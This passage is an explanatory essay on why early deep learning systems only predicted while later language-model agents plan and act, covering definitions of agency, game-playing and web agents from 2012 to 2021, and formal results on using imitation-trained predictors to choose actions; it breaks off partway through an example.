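# From predicting to acting: why early deep learning systems were passive, and what tool use changed

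## What it means to predict, plan and act

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules that people wrote by hand. It became central to artificial intelligence after 2012, when a deep network made a breakthrough in sorting photographs into categories. For most of the next decade, the networks in general use produced an output and stopped. They labelled images, translated sentences or continued a piece of text, and people decided what to do with the result. Large language models, which are deep networks trained on text, began the same way. They now also edit files, run programs and search the web, and they use the result of each step to choose the next.

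Early deep networks generally neither planned nor acted, while later ones did both. Some early networks did act, and by 2015 they were learning video games by trial and error, but a network trained on one game was of no use outside it. There was not yet a general-purpose network that could take an unfamiliar job described in ordinary language and carry it out.

### One failing test

Suppose the task is to fix a program that reads numbers from a file and reports their average. A test runs it on an empty file, where the correct answer is 0, but the program crashes. The likely cause is the line that divides the sum by the number of entries, since an empty file has none.

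A predictor is a system that estimates something (a label, a probability, the next word) and is trained only to make that estimate accurate. For example, a code-completion model takes the program up to the cursor and suggests the next line, probably the one that most programmers have written at that point, and the programmer decides whether to keep it.

A planner finds a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal, whether or not it carries them out. Here the plan would be to check for an empty list, return 0 in that case, and run the test again. Even an excellent plan doesn't fix the program unless something carries it out.

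An agent chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. It edits the code, runs the test and reads the error. Suppose the test fails again with a new message, because the part of the program that reads the input file returns no list when the file is empty, and the new line tries to check the list's length. The agent widens the check to cover missing data and runs the test again. The planner's list of steps did not include this change, and the planner could not see the second error.

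In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents as performing actions, observing the effects and using the feedback to adapt their policy, the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. They build an agent from a language model and a "harness", also called a scaffold. The harness is ordinary program code that prepares the model's input, runs external tools for it and keeps the loop going. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, also treats this closed loop as the defining property of an agent. This excludes a single call to a model, as well as a fixed script, such as one that runs a test every night and emails the result to the same address whatever happened.

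*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier work from some of the same group as the textbook, summarizes the contrast as "Models predict, agents reason, act, and interact." The line is handy, but it groups reasoning with acting, and a system can do either without the other.

### How a network learns

A neural network takes numbers in, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and gives numbers out. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In supervised learning, engineers start from a fixed dataset that pairs each input x, such as a photograph, with the correct answer y, such as "cat". The network computes its own estimate, and a loss function measures how far this is from y. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each of the network's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the loss would be a little lower. Training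 repeats this over the whole dataset, often many times. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training.

Language models learn in nearly the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is the correct answer for the text before it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A network that estimates the probability of each next token well therefore also estimates the probability of the passage well. Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, consists only of learning to predict the next token. To write, the model makes a forward pass that gives a probability for every possible next token. The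 software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Both methods are what van Duijn and colleagues call offline, meaning that the data exist before training starts. A small calculation with the failing test shows what this leaves out. Suppose that 100 files in the training text reach the same point as the broken program. In 80 of them the next line divides straight away, and in the other 20 it first checks that there is something to divide. If the network gives probability p to dividing straight away, the standard loss over the 100 files is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8.

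0.8 is the correct probability that this line comes next. It would still be correct if the line crashed the program every time, because nobody ran the code during training and the formula has no term for what the line does. The network's predictions also don't affect the data, so file 101 is the same whatever the network predicted for file 100.

Another way to train the network is to have it propose lines, run the test on each, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a crash. Only the line with the check passes, so if the network proposes the other line with probability p, the average reward is 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0. The two procedures therefore train the same network to favor opposite choices between the same two lines.

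Training text contains many error messages that programmers ran into, along with their fixes, so a predictor can learn a good deal about the consequences of other people's edits, but it gets no feedback on its own edits. The argument also holds only while the dataset stays fixed. If a company trains a network to predict which articles people will click, and keeps retraining it on the clicks of people who saw its recommendations, the network's past outputs shape its training data. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a simple predictive algorithm, under some training procedures, shifted users' interests when it was supposed to get better at predicting them.

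The procedure with the reward is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward followed them. In the usual notation, an agent in state s takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy π, which maps states to actions. The method is online, meaning that it generates its own data during training. This creates difficulties that supervised learning does not have. The policy has to explore, because one that only repeats what has already worked covers little of its environment and may get stuck on a mediocre solution. The reward may also arrive many steps after the action that earned it. The great attraction, van Duijn and colleagues observe, is that recognising a good output is usually easier than producing one for a labelled dataset. In the failing-test example, running the test takes a moment, while writing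 the right repair takes somebody who understands the program.

### Three questions for classifying a system

Systems that share a label such as "agent" can differ in three ways that matter later: whether their outputs change what they see next, whether they compare possible futures before they answer, and whether their training used the consequences of their outputs.

To separate agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, ask whether a system's actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the pay slips it prints do not normally alter what it reads the next time. A thermostat switches on the heater and then measures a warmer room, so it counts as an agent, as they acknowledge. Whether a system is an agent always depends on its setting, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being one in a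 room without light.

A system can act without comparing possible futures. Franklin and Graesser report a 1991 classification in which the thermostat is a "regulation agent". It reacts to each reading as it arrives, and it neither plans nor learns.

The question about training comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Discovering Agents* calls a system an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only three times in four and otherwise slides the other way. Going right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30 per cent. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two figures swap. A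 mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change now goes left, and this adaptation makes it an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

The thermostat fails this standard because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if the heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy is frozen after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. For a trained network, it is therefore useful to find out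 what the training rewarded. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) depends on this: a scaffold may use a predictor to search and gather information, but training the predictor itself on the results brings back a pressure to produce outputs for their effects.

Applied to five familiar systems, the questions give five different profiles.

| System | Does its output change what it sees next? | Does it compare possible futures? | Did its training use the consequences of its outputs? |
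|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No | No |
| Route finder | No | Yes | No: programmers wrote the search |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No: designers set the rule |
| Chat model | Only through the user's replies | Open to dispute | Partly: people rated its replies |
| Coding agent | Yes | Often, in writing | Depends on the model inside |

The route finder compares many routes but only displays the best one, while the thermostat controls a heater without comparing any alternatives. A system can therefore plan without acting or act without planning, and neither ability requires a neural network.

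A chat model is hard to classify because every token it writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next forward pass, so its output always changes what it sees, but nothing arrives from outside until the user answers. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating a single reply as evidence of "model behavior" and as agent behaviour once it forms part of an unfolding task or interaction. A chat model will write out a list of steps if a user asks for a plan, but only experiments can settle whether it compares alternatives first. Plaat and colleagues list several training stages after pretraining, including one that fits the model to users' preferences, often by reinforcement learning on human feedback. A human rating is a limited kind of consequence, because the rater judges how a suggested code repair reads and nobody checks whether the program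 ran.

The coding agent may contain the same network as the chat model. Without the scaffold that runs the tests, the network can only suggest code, even though its parameters are unchanged. Two coding agents that look alike in use can also have been trained differently. One network may have learned only from text and ratings, while developers rewarded the other for passing tests over many thousands of attempts.

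### The dispute over the word "agency"

Much of the literature uses the word "agent" for a system that predicts, plans and acts, but there is no agreed definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, says that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as work still to be done, and describes two traditions. One defines an agent as a maximiser of some utility. The other, from theoretical neuroscience, defines it as an active predictor that updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimising the same quantity, and it draws no sharp line between predictors and agents.

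The most common approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that raise it: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how much it affects the world without a person in between, how far it behaves as if pursuing an objective, and how far ahead it plans. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. They argue that autonomy alone is not enough, since a factory robot can run for months without an operator but only perform one task. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also treats agency as a spectrum, and adds design features such as tool use and letting the language model decide what happens next. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that its account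 of agency does not require human-like mental states.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject this whole approach and cite Chan and colleagues as an example of it. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to things, and that it comes with accountability. Others may praise or blame the agent, expect reasons from it, and hold it to duties. In their view, no list of one system's features can amount to agency, so talk of "increasing agency" makes no sense. Five of the six definitions from the 1990s that they examined placed agency wholly in the individual system and left out accountability. Their example of agency by social licence is self-driving cars, for which the State of California has both granted and revoked that licence. They also think companies have a motive to persuade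 the public that their products are agents, because they can then blame the products.

Chan and colleagues had already tried to answer the worry about blame by separating agency from responsibility, noting that the law can hold employers liable when employees cause harm. They add that denying software any agency would make it harder to notice when people are handing control to it. They and Timaite and Castelle largely agree on who should answer for the damage, but disagree on whether anyone can study agency by examining a system on its own. The failing test suggests that such an examination can answer some questions but not who is accountable. Anyone can check the scaffold's records to see whether the error message went back into the model, and the answer doesn't depend on social attitudes. But the records don't show who is accountable if the repair destroys a customer's data. Timaite and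 Castelle are persuasive about accountability, but their argument doesn't affect the three questions above.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a different challenge in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that agency can be judged only relative to a frame of reference that the observer chooses. The frame determines the system's boundary, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes of behaviour count as adaptation. Without such a choice, even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has a goal of 20 degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective, so it could not be an objective feature of anything. The objection has some force against the claim about goals, but much less against the claim about boundaries.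 Anyone who tests a coding agent has to decide where its boundary lies, because the network alone turns text into more text, while the network and its scaffold together edit files.

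## What deep learning systems did from 2012 to 2021

### Networks that left the acting to people

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, later known as AlexNet, learned from about 1.2 million labelled pictures. For each new picture it gave 1,000 probabilities, one per category, and a person, or a program that a person had written, decided what to do with them. Error rates on ImageNet fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016, according to *Universe* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of a research platform. The later, more accurate classifiers still only assigned pictures to categories.

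Neural networks became the main method for machine translation in the mid-2010s. They learned from pairs of sentences, one in each language, and wrote the translation one token at a time. A reader then used the translation or corrected it.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were language models that only continued text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could often pick up a new task without further training from a few examples in its input, such as three English words with their French equivalents. Earlier networks lacked this kind of generality. But if someone asked GPT-3 to book a flight, it could only write about booking one, unless a programmer had built software around it to act on its output.

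### Networks that played games

Deep networks that acted appeared almost as early. In 2013 DeepMind introduced DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each joystick action a in the current state s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Training moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward r just earned plus the estimated value of the best next action, discounted by a factor γ. To choose each action, the program makes one forward pass and takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN was therefore an agent, but it did not compare possible futures while it played. By 2015 DeepMind had applied the same design to 49 games, training a new network for each.

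AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, did compare possible future positions, using a procedure that DeepMind's programmers had written. Its policy network gave a probability for each possible move. This network was first trained to predict strong human players' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning in games against versions of itself. A value network estimated which side would win from a given position. AlphaGo looked ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, an ordinary program that contained the rules of Go and could work out the position after any series of moves.

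The search repeats one cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle starts from the current position and goes down the tree of possible continuations, always choosing the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the continuations already tried through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where N is the number of those tries. When the search reaches a new position, the value network and a quick simulated game estimate who is winning, and the search updates Q for every move that led there. Suppose one move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and N = 9, and another has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and N = 1. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the totals are 0.54 and 0.60, so the search next tries the second move, which it has hardly explored. When time runs out, the program plays the move it tried most often.

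DeepMind measured how much the search improved the play of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never have beaten the full program.

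DeepMind's MuZero (2019) no longer needed to be given the rules. It replaced the simulator with a learned world model, an estimate of what state follows from each action. It used this model to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, with separate training for each. The tree search that ran on the model was still hand-written.

OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five, did not use tree search. It learned by playing against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. A match lasts around 45 minutes and takes thousands of decisions, so a policy without an explicit planner could play purposefully for that long. The system's results don't show whether the network compared possible futures internally.

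### Why the skills stayed in the game

AlphaGo's policy network had one output for each point on a Go board, so it could not output a chess move. OpenAI complained in 2016 that nobody could explain the rules of another board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. Researchers also normally started each network from random parameters and, in OpenAI's description, let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials".

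The policies could also succeed without learning anything useful for other tasks. *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024) describes an experiment on text adventure games, where the player reads a description and types a command. Shunyu Yao and his co-workers replaced every description and command with a hash, a meaningless code that is always the same for the same text. The agent's average score over 12 games rose slightly, from 21 to 25 per cent. The agent could not have been using the meaning of the words. It had apparently memorised which code to send in response to which, and this would not help it in a game with different text.

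OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* found something similar in image-based games. Agents practised on levels in a fixed order and became competent at the first several. The paper called this "an illusion of meaningful progress", because the agents did poorly when the test presented levels in random order.

More varied training did help. DeepMind (2021) trained agents on a huge range of generated games and tested them on games and worlds it had kept out of training. But all of these games and worlds came from one simulated family, so even good results are weak evidence of whether an agent could use a spreadsheet.

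### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI tried to go directly from games to general computer use. Universe, released in December 2016, gave an agent the screen of a remote computer as pixels and let it control the computer with a virtual keyboard and mouse. In principle, this interface worked for any program a person could use. The release included about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games. The goal was a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that an agent that did well by "applying its prior knowledge" would be significantly more intelligent than anything that existed then.

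The agents had little prior knowledge to apply. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, sometimes after behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did in recorded examples. An early success was Pong at four times the normal speed. After an hour of training, the agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version scored −11. Pong at that speed depends on reflexes, and it awards a point every few seconds. Training also worked on racing games. On some browser tasks, reinforcement learning failed because the agent did not find the rewarded actions, but behaviour cloning from human recordings solved them.

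The browser tasks grew into World of Bits, which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) presented as a way to train agents on the internet itself. Its simpler part, Mini World of Bits, had 100 small web pages, each with an instruction at the top and buttons, text fields, sliders or date pickers below. Rewards ran from −1 for failure to 1 for success. For realistic tasks, crowdworkers wrote questions and recorded themselves answering them on real websites. The researchers saved the web traffic so that an agent could practise on a copy that never changed, and could search for flights without sending requests to an airline's website.

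Agents trained with behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks, but Shi and colleagues concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

Suppose a booking takes six correct clicks in order, with 20 places to click each time. An agent clicking at random would succeed on average once in 20⁶, or 64 million, attempts, with no sign of progress until then. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, identified this as a notable problem on web tasks, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. Training on recordings of people doing the task makes the agent less dependent on luck, but small errors can then lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

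OpenAI soon gave up on Universe. It wrote in *Retro Contest* (2018) that it had not obtained good results because the environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because reading the game state from the screen was often unreliable. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on World of Bits, gave a different reason in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the project "way too early" because the rewards were too sparse and the networks lacked the representations that language models now get from pretraining.

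The two accounts are compatible, but the engineering faults can't be the full explanation. The Retro Contest used a more reliable platform and tested a much easier kind of transfer, from some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games to others. Algorithms had about 18 hours of play on each new level. People scored far higher after two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each new one. Training first on the training levels nearly doubled one standard algorithm's score, so some skill carried over, but far too little to match people.

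### Four explanations for the lack of general agents

| System | Training signal | Who planned | Who acted | Did the skill transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Correct labels | Nobody | People | To other image tasks, after more training |
| Translation networks | Human translations | Nobody | People | Not beyond translation |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Next token of existing text | People, as far as anyone acted | People | Yes, to many text tasks |
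| DQN | Game score | Nobody | The network | No, one network per game |
| AlphaGo | Human moves, then wins and losses | Hand-written search | The program | No |
| MuZero | Game results and scores | Hand-written search on a learned model | The program | No, separate training per game |
| Dota system | Wins and smaller rewards along the way | No separate planner | The network | No |
| Universe and World of Bits agents | Human recordings and task rewards | No separate planner | The network | No general agent resulted |

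An explanation of this period has to account for why the systems that acted were narrow and why GPT-3, which had the broadest skills, did not act.

The training objective explains much of the passivity. Nobody rewarded AlexNet or GPT-3 for the effects of their outputs, which affected the world only through people. But reward did not make DQN or AlphaGo general, so a different objective could not have been enough. A predictive objective also does not rule out action. The browser agents trained by behavioral cloning learned only to predict what a person would do next, and they acted because a program turned each prediction into a click.

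The content of the training data also mattered. A network trained on labelled photographs has no actions to imitate. World of Bits supplied recorded actions, and its agents improved but still performed well below people. Its recordings covered few tasks compared with web text, so the project shows only that a modest collection was not enough, and a far larger one might have worked.

The lack of a general interface is the weakest of the explanations. Universe had one in 2016, and the *Computer-Using Agent* that OpenAI released in January 2025 used the same combination of pixels, mouse and keyboard. It completed 58.1 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites, and 87 per cent in WebVoyager, a mostly easier test on live ones. But a general interface does make learning harder. Yao points out in *Research Statement* that an Atari agent chooses among tens of fixed actions,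 while a web agent could type billions of different search queries.

The remaining factor is prior knowledge, meaning whatever the agent knows before it starts to learn a task. In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Yao argues that reinforcement learning has three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For a long time, researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. OpenAI also worked on the environment in its Universe and World of Bits projects, but these did not produce a general agent. In Yao's view, the priors were missing, and they came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning. A person who has never seen a particular airline's website knows what a departure date is and roughly what the search button will do, whereas an agent starting from random parameters has to discover both by clicking.

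Yao had already tested part of this idea. The text game Zork recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. In work he describes in his dissertation, he and his colleagues trained GPT-2 further on records of people playing text games so that it would suggest sensible commands. A reinforcement learning agent then learned which suggestions to take. On 28 games that GPT-2 had not seen, the full system earned 9.4 per cent of the available score. It earned 6.8 per cent when the language model was trained on the game records without pretraining, and 1.8 per cent with the pretrained model but no reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore raised the score with little else changed. Reinforcement learning raised it more, but the full system still played badly.

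Sparse reward did not always prevent learning, at least on small pages with known goals. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) describes a reinforcement learning agent that reached 100 per cent success on several difficult World of Bits tasks without human recordings, partly by generating simpler instructions for itself to practise on. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues against next-token prediction as the source of prior knowledge, but hardly suggests that agents can do without such knowledge. It proposes learning to reason from reward from the start, citing evidence that leading language models of the time struggled with simple algorithms in obscure programming languages, though they solved the same problems easily in Python.

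Yao's explanation still seems the best of the four, because it fits both the narrow abilities of the game-playing systems and the broad abilities of GPT-3. But history alone cannot show how much of the later progress came from pretraining. Yao's recipe for modern agents also includes scale in data and computing power. OpenAI's Casey Chu, who worked on the ChatGPT agent released in 2025, told an interviewer that the computer-use part of the project was codenamed "World of Bits 2". The Decoder reports his rough guess that its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as the original World of Bits. The 2025 agent also started from a pretrained model, as did earlier systems that connected language models to tools, such as WebGPT and ReAct. To separate the effects of pretraining and computation, someone would have to train a network from random parameters on the same web tasks, with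 the 2025 amount of computation, and compare it with a pretrained one.

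## Formal results on using a predictor to choose actions

The browser agents of 2017 learned to predict a person's next click, and a program then made that click. A program can do the same with any model that predicts a competent person's actions. It carries out the predicted action, adds the result to the history and gets the next prediction. If this always worked, a company could turn an accurate predictor into an equally capable agent without any reward signal.

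Several papers have worked out when using a predictor to choose actions succeeds and when it fails. Most study problems small enough to solve exactly, so they can prove their results under stated conditions. These proofs can't show how often a large language model meets those conditions.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one kind of failure with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

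This model can predict as well as the recordings allow. Before the expert moves, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, it assigns the prize a probability of 1 and is always right.

When the model chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. This choice enters its history in the same form as the expert's choices did. In the recordings, an opened box always held the prize, so the model again gives the prize a probability of 1, as it would have for box 2. But it will find the prize only half the time.

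To see where the mistake comes from, let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. Bayes' rule gives the probability of θ after seeing a:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The expert never opens the wrong box, so P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives a probability of 1 that the opened box has the prize. This is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on the prize's location. A random pick doesn't depend on the location, so it is no evidence of where the prize is. The correct calculation for a random pick treats it as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that someone set the variable from outside. The factor P(a | θ) then drops out, leaving P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, so the probability of finding the prize is 1/2.

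Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion, and over repeated choices it also leads to worse actions. In their gambling example, one of five levers pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary lever as on the best one, so the odds that lever 3 is the best, rather than any particular other lever, should fall by a factor of three. But if the model counts its own pull as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best lever as any particular other one. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident that lever 3 is the best after losing on it.

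In one run of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake pulled lever 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. In two more runs, the model settled once on another wrong lever and once on the right one. In three runs where the model treated the pulls as interventions, it tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling the best one. These runs are too few to measure how often the mistake matters, but the doubling of the odds follows exactly from the probabilities.

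A language model can run into the same problem because the tokens it writes are added to its input, alongside the user's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually looked it up, so on the next forward pass the model's guess looks like a name someone has checked, and the text that follows may build on it.

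Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy with two training signals, which they call factual and counterfactual teaching. Factual teaching applies to observations. The network predicts the next observation, and training compares the prediction with what happened. Counterfactual teaching applies to actions. The network predicts what the expert would do, and the software draws the network's own action from that prediction and adds it to the history. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what the right action would have been. The loss depends on the probability the network gave the expert's action, whichever action it took itself. In the box game, the network would find the frog in half of its own attempts, and so learn to give the prize a probability of 1/2 after its own choices.

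The network also has to distinguish tokens it produced from tokens other people wrote. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. For a sequence of three binary tokens, this gives 64 possible histories instead of 8.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is present during training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the network and the expert disagree. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the network opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 1 can't replace it, because the prize may have been in a different place. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

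They also say that self-delusion could be negligible in many domains, because the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A coding model that can see the whole program, the failing test and the error message has little room for this kind of error. The risk is greater if the programmers it learned from had read a server log that the recordings leave out.

### How small errors add up

An imitator can fail even when it sees everything the expert saw. Recordings of a good expert contain few mistakes, so the imitator's first mistake may put it in a situation the recordings don't cover.

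Suppose an imitator trained by behaviour cloning has a task of 50 steps and goes wrong at each step with probability 0.01. Suppose also that it never recovers, so it loses the step with the first mistake and every step after it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the general calculation. The first mistake falls on step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and it costs 51 − t steps. Adding the cost over all 50 steps gives the average loss:

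0.01 × 50 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 49 + … + 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ × 1 ≈ 10.9 steps

If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 steps. Doubling the task to 100 steps doubles this figure to 1.0 but raises the loss without recovery from 10.9 to 37.2.

Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound in 2010, which Rajaraman and colleagues restate. If a task has H steps, each worth at most one point, and the imitator errs with probability ε, its expected score is at most about min{H, εH²} points below the expert's. In the example above, the bound is 25 points.

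The usual way to reduce the loss is DAgger, an algorithm Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. The learner acts with its current policy, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Training on these labels teaches the learner how to continue after its own mistakes.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) express this with a number μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When every step can earn a point, the standard bound on lost reward grows with H² for behaviour cloning and with μH for DAgger. A coding agent can undo a bad edit in a step or two, so μ is small and DAgger's bound grows linearly with H. But if the agent can delete the only copy of a customer's data, one action may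 lose all the reward, so μ can be as large as H and DAgger's bound is no better than behaviour cloning's.

DAgger resembles counterfactual teaching because both query an expert about situations the learner's own actions led to. But Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger was designed for unfamiliar states, and it becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion, by contrast, remains no matter how large the network is or how many recordings it has.

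Rajaraman and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even questioning the expert doesn't remove the quadratic growth in loss. The learner may later reach states that never came up during training, where it has no information about what the expert would do or what its own actions would lead to. The guarantee improves if the learner starts with a full description of how the environment responds to every action. For a deterministic expert and a fixed number of recordings, the loss then grows no faster than H^1.5.

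### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster and colleagues argue that the case against recordings alone depended partly on how earlier work measured error. The standard analysis counts the steps on which the imitator disagrees with the expert. They instead analyse the log loss, the one used in pretraining, with p as the probability the imitator gave to the expert's action at each step. With n recordings and a finite set Π of candidate policies, they prove that the imitator's expected loss of reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

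R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward that an episode can give. The number of steps doesn't appear.

Their proof is based on whole episodes. The imitator and a deterministic expert go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert or the imitator. Switching from the expert's states to the imitator's therefore adds no error. A disagreement lowers an episode's total reward by at most R, and minimising the log loss keeps episodes with disagreements rare, however long the episodes are.

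This is consistent with the figure of 10.9 steps, which assumed an error rate of 1 per cent for tasks of any length. Under the conditions of the new result, the error rate per step falls as tasks get longer. In the example, the imitator has about a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 50 steps. For this chance to stay the same over 100 steps, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent. The average loss would then be 21.5 steps out of 100, almost the same share as 10.9 out of 50.

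The result requires the expert's policy to be one of the candidates and the total reward to be limited. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss grows linearly with H. The policy also has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise log|Π| generally grows with the length of the task. The expert must always act the same way in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H² when every step earns reward.

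Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues show that no method of questioning the expert beats recordings in general. They also construct cases where questioning does help, for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct on the next step. DAgger can learn the correction, while a method with only recordings must learn the difficult first action.

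Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They used reinforcement learning to train experts to control a simulated walking figure and to play the Atari game BeamRider, and trained imitators on recordings of those experts. With rewards scaled so that longer episodes were not worth more, the imitators' shortfall relative to the experts did not grow significantly with episode length. The shortfall did grow with length on a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

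The imitators in these experiments had the same architecture as the experts, so a perfect copy was always possible. It is less clear whether a language model can copy the people who wrote its training text, and different people write different things in the same situation. The quadratic bound is therefore a weaker argument against behaviour cloning than it seemed before 2024, but the new bound isn't guaranteed to hold for language models. The new bound also assumes that the learner can observe everything the expert's action depends on, so it doesn't apply to the box game.

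### Planning for somebody else's mistakes

Another problem arises when the recordings come from people of varying ability. Conditioning the model's predictions on a good result is a way to ask only for what successful people did, but Douglas and colleagues show that the model may then choose its next action as if somebody less competent were going to choose the later ones. They call this predictor-policy incoherence.

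In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins. A player who starts with diamonds but later chooses hearts loses, and a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever the later choices. The best strategy is therefore to choose diamonds every time.

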